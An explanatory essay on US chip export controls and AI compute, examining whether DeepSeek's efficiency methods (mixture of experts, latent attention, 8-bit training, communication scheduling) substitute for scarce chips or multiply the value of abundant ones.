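# Algorithmic efficiency and computing power under chip export controls

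## Chips, export controls and the two arguments about efficiency

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, on the premise that a country short of such chips will build weaker AI. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, cast doubt on that premise around the turn of 2025, when it released models nearly as good as the best American ones and reported a training cost of less than six million dollars. Some observers concluded that better methods can make up for missing chips, which is a reason to loosen the controls. Others concluded that better methods make every chip more useful and so favour whoever owns the most chips, which is a reason to tighten them.

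### What compute buys

"Compute" is the usual shorthand for the computing power that goes into AI, which can be measured in chips or in operations. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, because a GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once.

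A lab needs compute well before it has a finished model. Researchers test ideas on small models, and they now also run AI agents that help with the experiments. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim compare this work to chemistry, where a lab tries many mixtures, discards most of them and uses up resources on the failures too. The lab then trains its model in a long run that adjusts the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers. More compute at this stage improves the model in a fairly regular way, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law.

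Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute for every answer it gives. Since late 2024, labs have also been able to improve answers by using more compute for inference, because "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do better the longer they work. Heim and Sihao Huang argue in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* that if AI systems take on the work of employees, compute could determine both how many of them a lab can put to work and how skilled each one is. Labs also use finished models to write training data for the next ones, so inference contributes to training.

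Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets out of a given amount of compute. It rises when someone finds a better model design, training procedure or way of fitting the calculation onto the hardware. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, gave a worked example with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. A lab then finds a method that halves the compute needed for any given result. The method has a compute-equivalent gain of two (Amodei calls this a "compute multiplier"), and the 40% model now costs $5 million to train. This drop in the cost of reaching a fixed capability is the access effect.

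The lab may instead keep spending $10 million. Its effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) then equals what $20 million bought before, and on Amodei's curve this performance effect raises the score from 40% to about 46%. Every efficiency gain can be used to cut spending or to improve performance, and a good part of the disagreement over DeepSeek comes from people considering only one of these. According to Amodei, leading labs regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and very occasionally 10x.

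### The controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, announced the first general restrictions in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machinery, and the part on chips took effect on 21 October. The bureau justified the rules by citing military uses in weapons design, battlefield planning and autonomous systems, as well as surveillance and human rights abuses.

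The chip rule left a loophole because it covered only chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. According to Gregory Allen's CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia's A100 and its coming H100 exceeded both. Officials assumed that designing a chip to stay under one of the thresholds would take years, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile have to use the V100, released in 2017. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny fuses that it can blow to switch off defective parts. It used them to slow the A100's interconnect without reducing its processing power, and could legally sell the result as the A800. With light re-engineering, it turned the H100 into the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek reports training its model. Former officials told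 CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not act until October 2023, and in those twelve months Nvidia's disclosed sales to China came to more than $9 billion, though some of that was for chips rarely used for AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule on 17 October 2023, in a package announced as *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Mondaq's *US Further Tightens Export Controls* explains that the new rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and so covered the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia could still sell a weaker chip, the H20. By Lin and Heim's figures, the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance. This makes the H20 poor for training, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which makes it rather good for inference.

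American policy on the H20 then changed twice within a year. NBC Miami reported that the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, described the restriction as indefinite. Over the summer the administration agreed to license sales after all, and by late August Nvidia was arguing that each licensed sale would benefit the American economy (Fortune, 2025). President Trump made a larger concession on 8 December, when he announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory, to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

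The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for such chips with a case-by-case review. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, the seller must certify that American customers will suffer no delay, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that the new policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That figure compares single chips on paper, and the possibility of a licence does not guarantee that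 any chips will be delivered.

All of these rules concerned where a chip goes, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in, for instance, a Malaysian data centre. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the efforts in Congress to close this route. Before Congress acted, the administration filed a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains it in detail. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip speed. This is equivalent to about 570 chips at the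 ceiling of the January rule, a small cluster by the standards of the leading labs. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

The phrase "under export controls" covers different situations. In early 2023, a Chinese lab could legally buy a chip close to the best in the world. In early 2024 it could buy an H20, and in May 2025 it could not be sure of getting even that. Anyone testing how the controls affected Chinese AI has to specify which of these periods they mean and account for the chips that labs had already bought.

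### January 2025

DeepSeek is an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Allen notes that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Dean Ball (2025) called R1 the first model to publicly match the performance of o1, a reasoning model from the American lab OpenAI. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

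Experts were less surprised than investors. Allen thought the efficiency gains were real but in line with a long trend, and that the surprising part was that they came from China. But by then people were already citing the low cost figure as evidence in an argument about export policy.

### Two chains of claims

According to the substitution argument, better algorithms can make up for a lab's shortage of chips. John Villasenor made this argument on 29 January in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He wrote that DeepSeek reached a very high level with a fraction of the compute that American labs thought necessary, and that scarcity drove its engineers to economise while abundance left American engineers under less pressure to do so. The argument also assumes that the savings are large enough to offset the shortage of chips and that rivals with more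 chips fail to make equal use of those savings, though its advocates tend to pass over this. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) comes closest to asserting it, stating that algorithmic innovations can "overcome scaling laws". Another article in The Diplomat (2025) adds that latecomers have an advantage, because the leaders pay for the first version of an invention and those who follow get it cheaply. If all of this holds, the controls do little to slow China down, and Villasenor thought they might even be speeding it up.

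The multiplier argument draws the opposite conclusion from the same gains, that controls on chips matter more after DeepSeek than before. Amodei made it within days of R1's release, and Heim, Huang, Lin and Allen made versions of it over the following weeks. They reason that a more efficient method multiplies whatever compute a lab already has, so a lab with ten times the chips gets ten times the benefit in effective compute. Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's innovations soon, insofar as the Americans had not already found them. Lin and Heim add that discovering new methods also takes chips, since a lab with more of them can run more experiments. Amodei claims that labs immediately spend the savings on smarter models, and Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, expected growth in the use of AI to outweigh the fall in its price. If each step is sound, demand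 for chips rises and relative compute still decides who leads.

Both sides accept that DeepSeek's methods worked. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, called them "genuine and impressive". They disagree about who else gets the efficiency gains, how soon, and how a shortage of chips affects the search for further gains. Lin and Heim concede that scarcity may encourage efficient methods, but add that it also limits the experiments through which people find them. They ask why, if having less compute made for better research, poor start-ups are not leading the field.

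Villasenor also concedes part of his opponents' case, perhaps unintentionally, when he warns that China will one day make leading chips of its own and will then have a powerful combination of computing capacity and efficient algorithms. This is a reason for worry only if chips remain valuable to a lab that already has the algorithms, as his opponents maintain. The multiplier argument, for its part, fails if a method stays with the lab that found it, or if the method works well on small clusters but adds little on large ones. It is also much weaker if, past some point, more effective compute no longer makes a difference to the contest.

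### Substitute or complement, and for what purpose

In the first argument, better algorithms are what economists call a substitute for chips, meaning they can take the place of chips, as margarine can replace butter in baking. In the second, they are a complement, meaning they make chips more valuable, as a bigger oven makes an extra sack of flour more useful to a baker. The same algorithm can be either, depending on what the lab is trying to do.

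Suppose a government wants only a fixed capability, a model good enough for a particular task, and does not care who has a better one. Efficiency then replaces chips, and given time it replaces nearly all of them. Lin and Heim cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both methods and hardware had improved. Export controls can delay a government from reaching its goal, but it is hard to see how they could prevent it permanently.

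Keeping up with a rival is harder than reaching a fixed level of capability, because the rival can improve too. On Amodei's curve, if a lab that spends $10 million and one that spends $100 million both make the twofold gain, the first rises from 40% to about 46% and the second from 60% to about 66%, so the gap stays at twenty points. To close it by efficiency alone, the smaller lab would need a tenfold gain that the larger lab did not have. The American government has wanted both to keep certain military capabilities out of China's reach and to maintain American leadership in technology. Officials wrote of both aims in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the October 2023 chip rule. An efficient Chinese model could defeat the first aim even if the United States kept its lead.

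A lab may also want to serve many people, in which case its need for chips depends on the total volume of inference. A method that halves the computing power needed for each answer lets the same chips serve twice as many users, but if a lower price or a better model more than doubles demand, the lab needs more chips than before. Even DeepSeek has run into this limit. According to Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, reports in China in November 2026 described new restrictions on its non-paying users to save scarce computing power: daily caps, a limit on input length, and an abrupt end to long conversations.

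## What DeepSeek did with restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made by modifying the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, describes two differences between the chips. The H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulating physics but hardly at all for language models. Its NVLink, the connection through which the eight chips in a server exchange data, carries 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. The two chips are equally fast at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used in AI training.

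This gives a way of checking how far the export rules shaped V3. If a method relieves slow traffic between chips, the H800 may well have been the reason for it. If it saves arithmetic or memory, a lab with H100s would want it just as much. (So would a lab with too few chips, but no lab has so many that it would turn the saving down.)

### Four methods

V3's largest saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts. A router scores these experts for each token and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring ones, while one additional expert handles every token. The layer then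 adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

A router tends to favour a few experts unless something corrects it, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but this makes the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's routing score. After each training step, it lowers the bias for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on a test of general knowledge fell slightly, but most others rose.

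Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta. This saving is unrelated to the H800's weakness. If anything, the design makes that weakness matter more, because the experts are on different chips and tokens have to be sent to them. In V3, sending them would have taken about as long as the computing. The idea also predates the controls, since Noam Shazeer and colleagues were using mixtures of experts in language models in 2017.

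The next method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it looks back at all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, in each layer and for each of its "attention heads", the components that look back. The chip must reread this whole key-value cache for every token it produces, so in long conversations memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, limits how fast the model can write.

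V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so an uncompressed cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild every head's keys and values. The cache also holds 64 numbers that encode the token's position. At two bytes per number over 61 layers, V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which shrinks its cache in a simpler way, uses 516. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, on chips that have 80 gigabytes of memory.

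Latent attention makes inference cheaper for anyone who runs the model. It does not work around a limit imposed by the export rules, because Nvidia did not reduce the H800's memory. The same is true of multi-token prediction, a smaller addition in which V3 also predicts the token after next. That prediction is correct 80 to 90% of the time, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications, where labs usually use 16 bits. In theory this doubles the speed, and it halves the memory the numbers take up. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so if a table contains one unusually large number, a scale wide enough to include it makes the small ones almost indistinguishable. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so that an outlier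 reduces precision only within its own group or block.

The chip also loses precision when it adds up a long series of 8-bit products. It keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in a test with 4,096 terms the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers moved the total into more precise storage after every 128 terms and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the attention calculation and the router, at higher precision throughout. In trials on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

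The flaw in the addition affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, though Zhao and colleagues know of no open large model before V3 that used it. The one real connection with the H800 is that DeepSeek sent tokens to their experts in 8-bit form, which halved the traffic in that direction.

That leaves the scheduling of communication, where the H800's limits would most likely show. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Tokens moved within a server over NVLink at about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, and between servers over InfiniBand, which gave each chip at most 50. The engineers therefore limited the router to experts on at most four servers per token. Each token crossed InfiniBand once per server, so at most four times instead of a possible eight, and NVLink then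 carried it to the right chips.

DeepSeek also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that hides most of the delay from the remaining traffic. It cuts the work into pieces and pairs them, so that a chip computes on one batch of text while it sends and receives data for another. It also feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends, so the chips spend less time idle. DualPipe requires a second copy of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to handle traffic, and wrote part of their code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips.

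Even this is less specific to the H800 than it looks. The four-server rule reduces traffic on InfiniBand, whereas Nvidia had slowed NVLink, the connection inside the server. NVLink is nominally nine times as fast as an InfiniBand link on an H100 but only four times as fast on an H800, so owners of H100s have, if anything, more reason to keep traffic inside the server. DeepSeek says DualPipe also reduces idle time when there is little communication to hide.

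DeepSeek's clearest adaptation was to train without tensor parallelism, a common technique in which the chips of one server share the calculation of each layer and constantly exchange partial results over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided it because the H800's NVLink was too slow. Each chip then had to hold more of the model, so the engineers saved memory in ways they might not have bothered with on H100s. They recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and they kept a running average of the parameters in the memory of the servers' CPUs.

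### The 5.576 million dollars

DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 chip-hours, teaching the model to handle long inputs took 119,000, and the final tuning of its answers took 5,000. The main training lasted about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

The reported chip hours are believable. At 250 billion operations per token, the main run needed about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip must have averaged some 385 trillion useful operations per second over those hours. Zhao and colleagues report measuring this rate on the cluster, and it is about 39% of the chip's 16-bit maximum, which is a normal level. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so they show only that its account is consistent. But researchers at the University of Virginia also calculated that the methods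 would give the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. Their paper, *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), adds that they have no technical evidence that the company evaded the controls.

The figure is misleading mainly when people take it for the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek stated plainly that it had left out earlier research and trial runs. Its report describes some of those trials. Pairs of runs tested the 8-bit format, the balancing of experts and multi-token prediction, each on a model of about 230 billion parameters and on between half a trillion and a trillion tokens. If these were six separate runs, they used about 18% as much compute as V3 itself, based on the operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for a model of that size. This estimate covers only the large trials that DeepSeek published.

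DeepSeek counts $10,000 for V3's final tuning. At this stage, V3 learned part of its reasoning from answers that an internal version of R1 had written, and for other subjects DeepSeek used answers from an older model, V2.5. The total excludes the cost of making those models, salaries, and the compute for serving users. DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out, so the $2 rental rate stands in for the cost of buying and running them.

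Estimates of the spending on servers are far larger. Allen's CSIS report cites the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated from anonymous industry sources that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Hopper chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. But the servers last for years and also run other models and perhaps the hedge fund's trading, so counting their full cost toward V3 would be as misleading as leaving it out.

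American figures have the opposite problem. Heim and Huang note in Just Security that when chief executives cite hundreds of millions of dollars, they probably include hardware, staff and research. A fairer comparison uses the cost of an American model's own training run. According to Amodei, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost about four to seven times as much as V3. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, Amodei described V3 as close in performance to American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal less cost.

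Part of this difference is due to the passage of time. Heim and Huang estimate that better algorithms halve training costs about every eight months, so a delay of that length accounts for a factor of two and leaves perhaps another factor of two or three attributable to DeepSeek. The models also had different strengths. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was well ahead of Sonnet in competition mathematics, but it solved 42.0% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with Sonnet's 50.8%.

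### Llama as a yardstick

Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives much larger ratios. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train the Llama model, according to the model card text in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. That is 11 times V3's total, yet V3 did better on most tests. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 11, but they warn that the models differ in their chips and in several methods, and that the estimate cannot account for differences in training data.

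Nearly all of the elevenfold difference comes from DeepSeek doing less arithmetic, mostly because of the mixture of experts. Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token, and Meta trained it on slightly more text, 15.6 trillion tokens, which together make a factor of 10.3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole run, so Meta's H100s averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, against 385 trillion for DeepSeek's H800s. (If Meta's hours include some work outside the main run, the real difference in speed is even smaller.) The 8-bit numbers, DualPipe and the hand-written code together got the H800s to work a little faster than Meta's unrestricted chips, which was an achievement but explains very little of the overall difference.

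Llama is also a poor proxy for the best American practice. Meta knew of the cheaper mixture-of-experts design but wrote that it had chosen a dense one "to maximize training stability". In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the design Meta used for its Llama models was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and inference cost.

Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba that DeepSeek also tested, is a better comparison. The scores below are for the models before final tuning. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions, MATH of competition problems, and TriviaQA of factual questions.

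| Model | Operations per token in training (billions) | Cache per token (kilobytes) | MMLU-Pro | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 | 70 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 394 | 328 | 58.3 | 54.4 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,448 | 516 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 82.7 |

Qwen uses less than a sixth of Llama's operations per token, yet it beats Llama on exam questions and mathematics, though it does much worse on facts. V3's saving per token is 9.8-fold compared with Llama but only 1.6-fold compared with Qwen. V3 is clearly a better model than Qwen, so its real advantage is larger than 1.6-fold, but a good part of its saving over Llama reflects Meta's caution rather than DeepSeek's ingenuity.

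### Did scarcity cause the ingenuity?

Villasenor argued in an article for Brookings that "scarcity fosters innovation". He made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and they seem to be for the final run. Meta's choice of a dense model also fits his account. A company with plenty of chips can spend extra compute on a design that is less likely to go wrong, which a company with 2,048 chips cannot do.

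The chip shortage was also real. Zhao and colleagues write that they had designed V3's network for up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. DeepSeek's engineers did not use tensor parallelism because of a limit that existed only to satisfy American regulations. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought V3's methods suited slow connections so well that they were strong evidence DeepSeek really had used H800s.

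The controls therefore probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But Villasenor's argument also requires that the controls made DeepSeek more efficient than it would otherwise have been, and the chronology does not fit that claim well.

In 2021, a year before the first controls, High-Flyer built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, then the best AI chips in the world. Allen counts only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, that had as many by mid-2022. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how High-Flyer built the cluster. Nvidia sold a standard server with eight tightly connected A100s and nine network cards. High-Flyer instead chose a version of the chip that plugs into ordinary server slots, and gave each server one network card. Each server had about 83% of the standard one's speed at 60% of the price, and the whole cluster cost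 about half as much as one built from Nvidia's servers.

The cheaper hardware was slow at moving data between chips, so the engineers compensated in software. They wrote their own program for combining results from many chips and had the chips communicate while computing. They later took the same approach with V3. They had chosen the cheaper hardware to save money, at a time when their chips were not restricted. The paper, published in 2024, does not date every piece of software, so some of the software may have been written after the controls began, but the decision to buy slower connections and compensate with code came before them. DeepSeek's paper on V3's hardware has fifteen authors, nine of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

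The habit may go back further, to the trading firm High-Flyer. Allen notes that such firms spend heavily on unorthodox ways to speed up their data centres, because a trade can depend on nanoseconds.

Latent attention and multi-token prediction make inference cheaper on any chip, and a mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic on any chip, so all three would have been useful even without export controls. The H800 was also close to the H100, the chip it was modified from. According to reporting by The Information that Allen cites, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the H800 was legally on sale, because the two chips were so similar.

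V3's costs don't need a special explanation either. Heim and Huang calculated that, on existing trends, the final training run for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. V3 was better than GPT-4 and cost nearly twice that. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. He sells competing models and wants the controls tightened, so his word alone is not enough evidence, but High-Flyer's purchases in 2021 support him.

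None of this proves that scarcity had no effect. A company that cannot buy more chips may well pursue savings more urgently than one that can, and we cannot know what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s. But the work most clearly due to the H800 mostly recovered speed that Nvidia had removed, while the large savings came from ideas that had other origins.

### What Liang said in 2024

Liang described one of those origins in July 2024, five months before V3, in an interview with the Chinese journalist Lily Yu. Latent attention began when a young researcher who had been reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed thought of designing an alternative. The company formed a team around the idea and spent months making it work. Liang also said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster's chips without asking for approval. Its researchers therefore do not seem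 to have been rationed, even if the company was short of chips by American standards.

He did want more chips. When Yu asked about plans to raise money, he replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of the controls have quoted this reply ever since as proof that the controls work. It is good evidence that the shortage hurt, since he had no obvious reason to volunteer it to a Chinese business publication. He also gave limited resources as a reason for studying new model designs, which supports Villasenor's argument.

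The other much-quoted part of the interview is Liang's estimate that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same results. Allen's CSIS report cites a figure of two to four times, from an interview with a Chinese outlet, and explains it as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. If Allen meant this interview, the translation does not support his explanation. Liang was answering a question about the gap between generations of model design, and his estimate did not factor in chips. He thought the best Chinese labs were behind the best in the world by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, so they needed twice the compute. They might also be behind by a factor of two in how much their models learned from a given amount of data, which would double the compute again.

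He was roughly estimating other companies' secrets, so the number itself should not carry much weight. But he was comparing methods, and he had good reason to know the Chinese ones. The controls had then been in force for 21 months, and he judged that labs short of chips were still using their chips less efficiently than labs that had plenty.

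## How an efficiency gain multiplies a compute budget

Liang expressed a difference in methods as a quantity of computing power when he estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same results. Both arguments about the export controls depend on this conversion. If a better method is equivalent to a certain number of chips, one can ask whether it makes up for the chips a lab lacks, and how much it helps a lab that already has plenty.

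### The access effect and the performance effect

The concepts of an access effect and a performance effect come from a paper about data rather than chips, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The paper examined whether AI systems able to learn from fewer examples would help small companies compete with firms that own enormous datasets, and concluded that this is only partly true. It described a system's performance as a function of the amount of training data, f(d), and assumed that more data always helps, but with eventually diminishing returns. On a graph with data on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical, better data efficiency moves the curve left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect). A small company can then build what only a large one could build before, but the large one can also build something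 better.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied this to compute. In their model, hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is a lab's investment in dollars, b is its compute budget in operations, and p is the performance of the trained model. The function f_h represents the price performance of hardware, and f_a represents algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time.

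OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But by 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, which had abilities in mathematics and coding that no earlier model had shown. Pilz and colleagues generalise this pattern by imagining a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all want an ability that appears once performance passes a certain level. The large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the large investor is far beyond it. They first assume that each spends the same amount every year, that all three benefit equally from new methods, and that nobody can use a model someone else has trained. None of these assumptions is quite true, and they later relax each one.

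Export controls interfere with f_h. An American lab with more money can usually turn it into more operations, while a Chinese lab may have the money but no one allowed to sell it the chips. Liang's remark that money had never been the problem fits this situation. f_a is the part of the formula that a lab in his position can still improve freely.

### One equation for both arguments

For most purposes a simpler formula will do. Let C be the compute that a lab puts into training, E its algorithmic efficiency and X its effective compute:

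X = E × C

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, made an early calculation of this kind. It found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 25-fold by 2018. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, meaning that someone who knew only the methods of 2012 would have had to scale up that year's largest training runs 7.5 million times to get the models of 2018. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative, since it applied the gain from a single image task to the largest runs of every kind.

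E also has no natural unit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is a relative measure, tied to a particular test of performance. A method might multiply effective compute by four on a test of predicting text and by much less on a test of writing software. The equation is therefore more useful for comparing two labs on the same test than for measuring either one alone.

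Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and someone finds a method that raises E tenfold. If only the smaller lab has the method, its effective compute rises from 10 to 100, the same as the larger lab's. The efficiency gain has made up for the shortage of chips, as Villasenor's argument for Brookings requires. If both labs have the method, the smaller one still reaches 100, but the larger one goes from 100 to 1,000. The larger lab gains 900 units of effective compute to the smaller lab's 90, and still has ten times as much.

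Both arguments about the controls therefore use the same equation. They differ over whether the efficiency gain E is shared among labs, which depends on how well labs keep secrets and how quickly they copy one another.

Neither side says much about efficiency gains that work like a fixed addition to a resource. Tucker and colleagues considered these gains, f(d + c), as well as gains that multiply the resource, f(a × d). Their example of an addition was transfer learning, in which a system starts from what it has learned on another dataset. A fixed addition helps the smaller lab much more. If a lab with 10 units of compute and a lab with 100 both receive something worth 10 units, the small one doubles its effective compute and the large one gains a tenth. A lab that builds on a model someone else has published gets roughly this kind of help, so a narrowing gap does not by itself show that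 the follower has better methods.

### Amodei's essay and the RAND commentary

On the curve in Amodei's essay, every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points to a score, so a twofold efficiency gain adds about six points at the same spending. He expects labs to use efficiency gains to raise scores rather than to spend less. He wrote that people expect AI to become cheap, as other products do, because they picture it as a single thing of constant quality.

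He used the same arithmetic to argue that DeepSeek's V3 was unremarkable. If the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and V3 was a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier in effective compute, then a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been exactly on trend. By the estimate in the previous section, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost perhaps four to seven times as much as V3, so DeepSeek fell a little short of the trend. DeepSeek did better than Heim and Huang's slower trend would predict, so whether V3 looks remarkable depends heavily on which trend is used.

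Amodei treated R1 differently. DeepSeek made it by adding reinforcement learning to V3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to good answers. Labs had only just begun using this method on a large scale to teach reasoning, and Amodei thought that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. At that price a shortage of chips hardly matters, because every serious lab can afford the next step. He expected this to last only until companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning, when those with larger budgets would again have an advantage.

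His case for the controls was mostly about the future. Based on reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, he guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many, but he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. On this view, it was neither surprising nor very important that a company with tens of thousands of chips had trained a good model.

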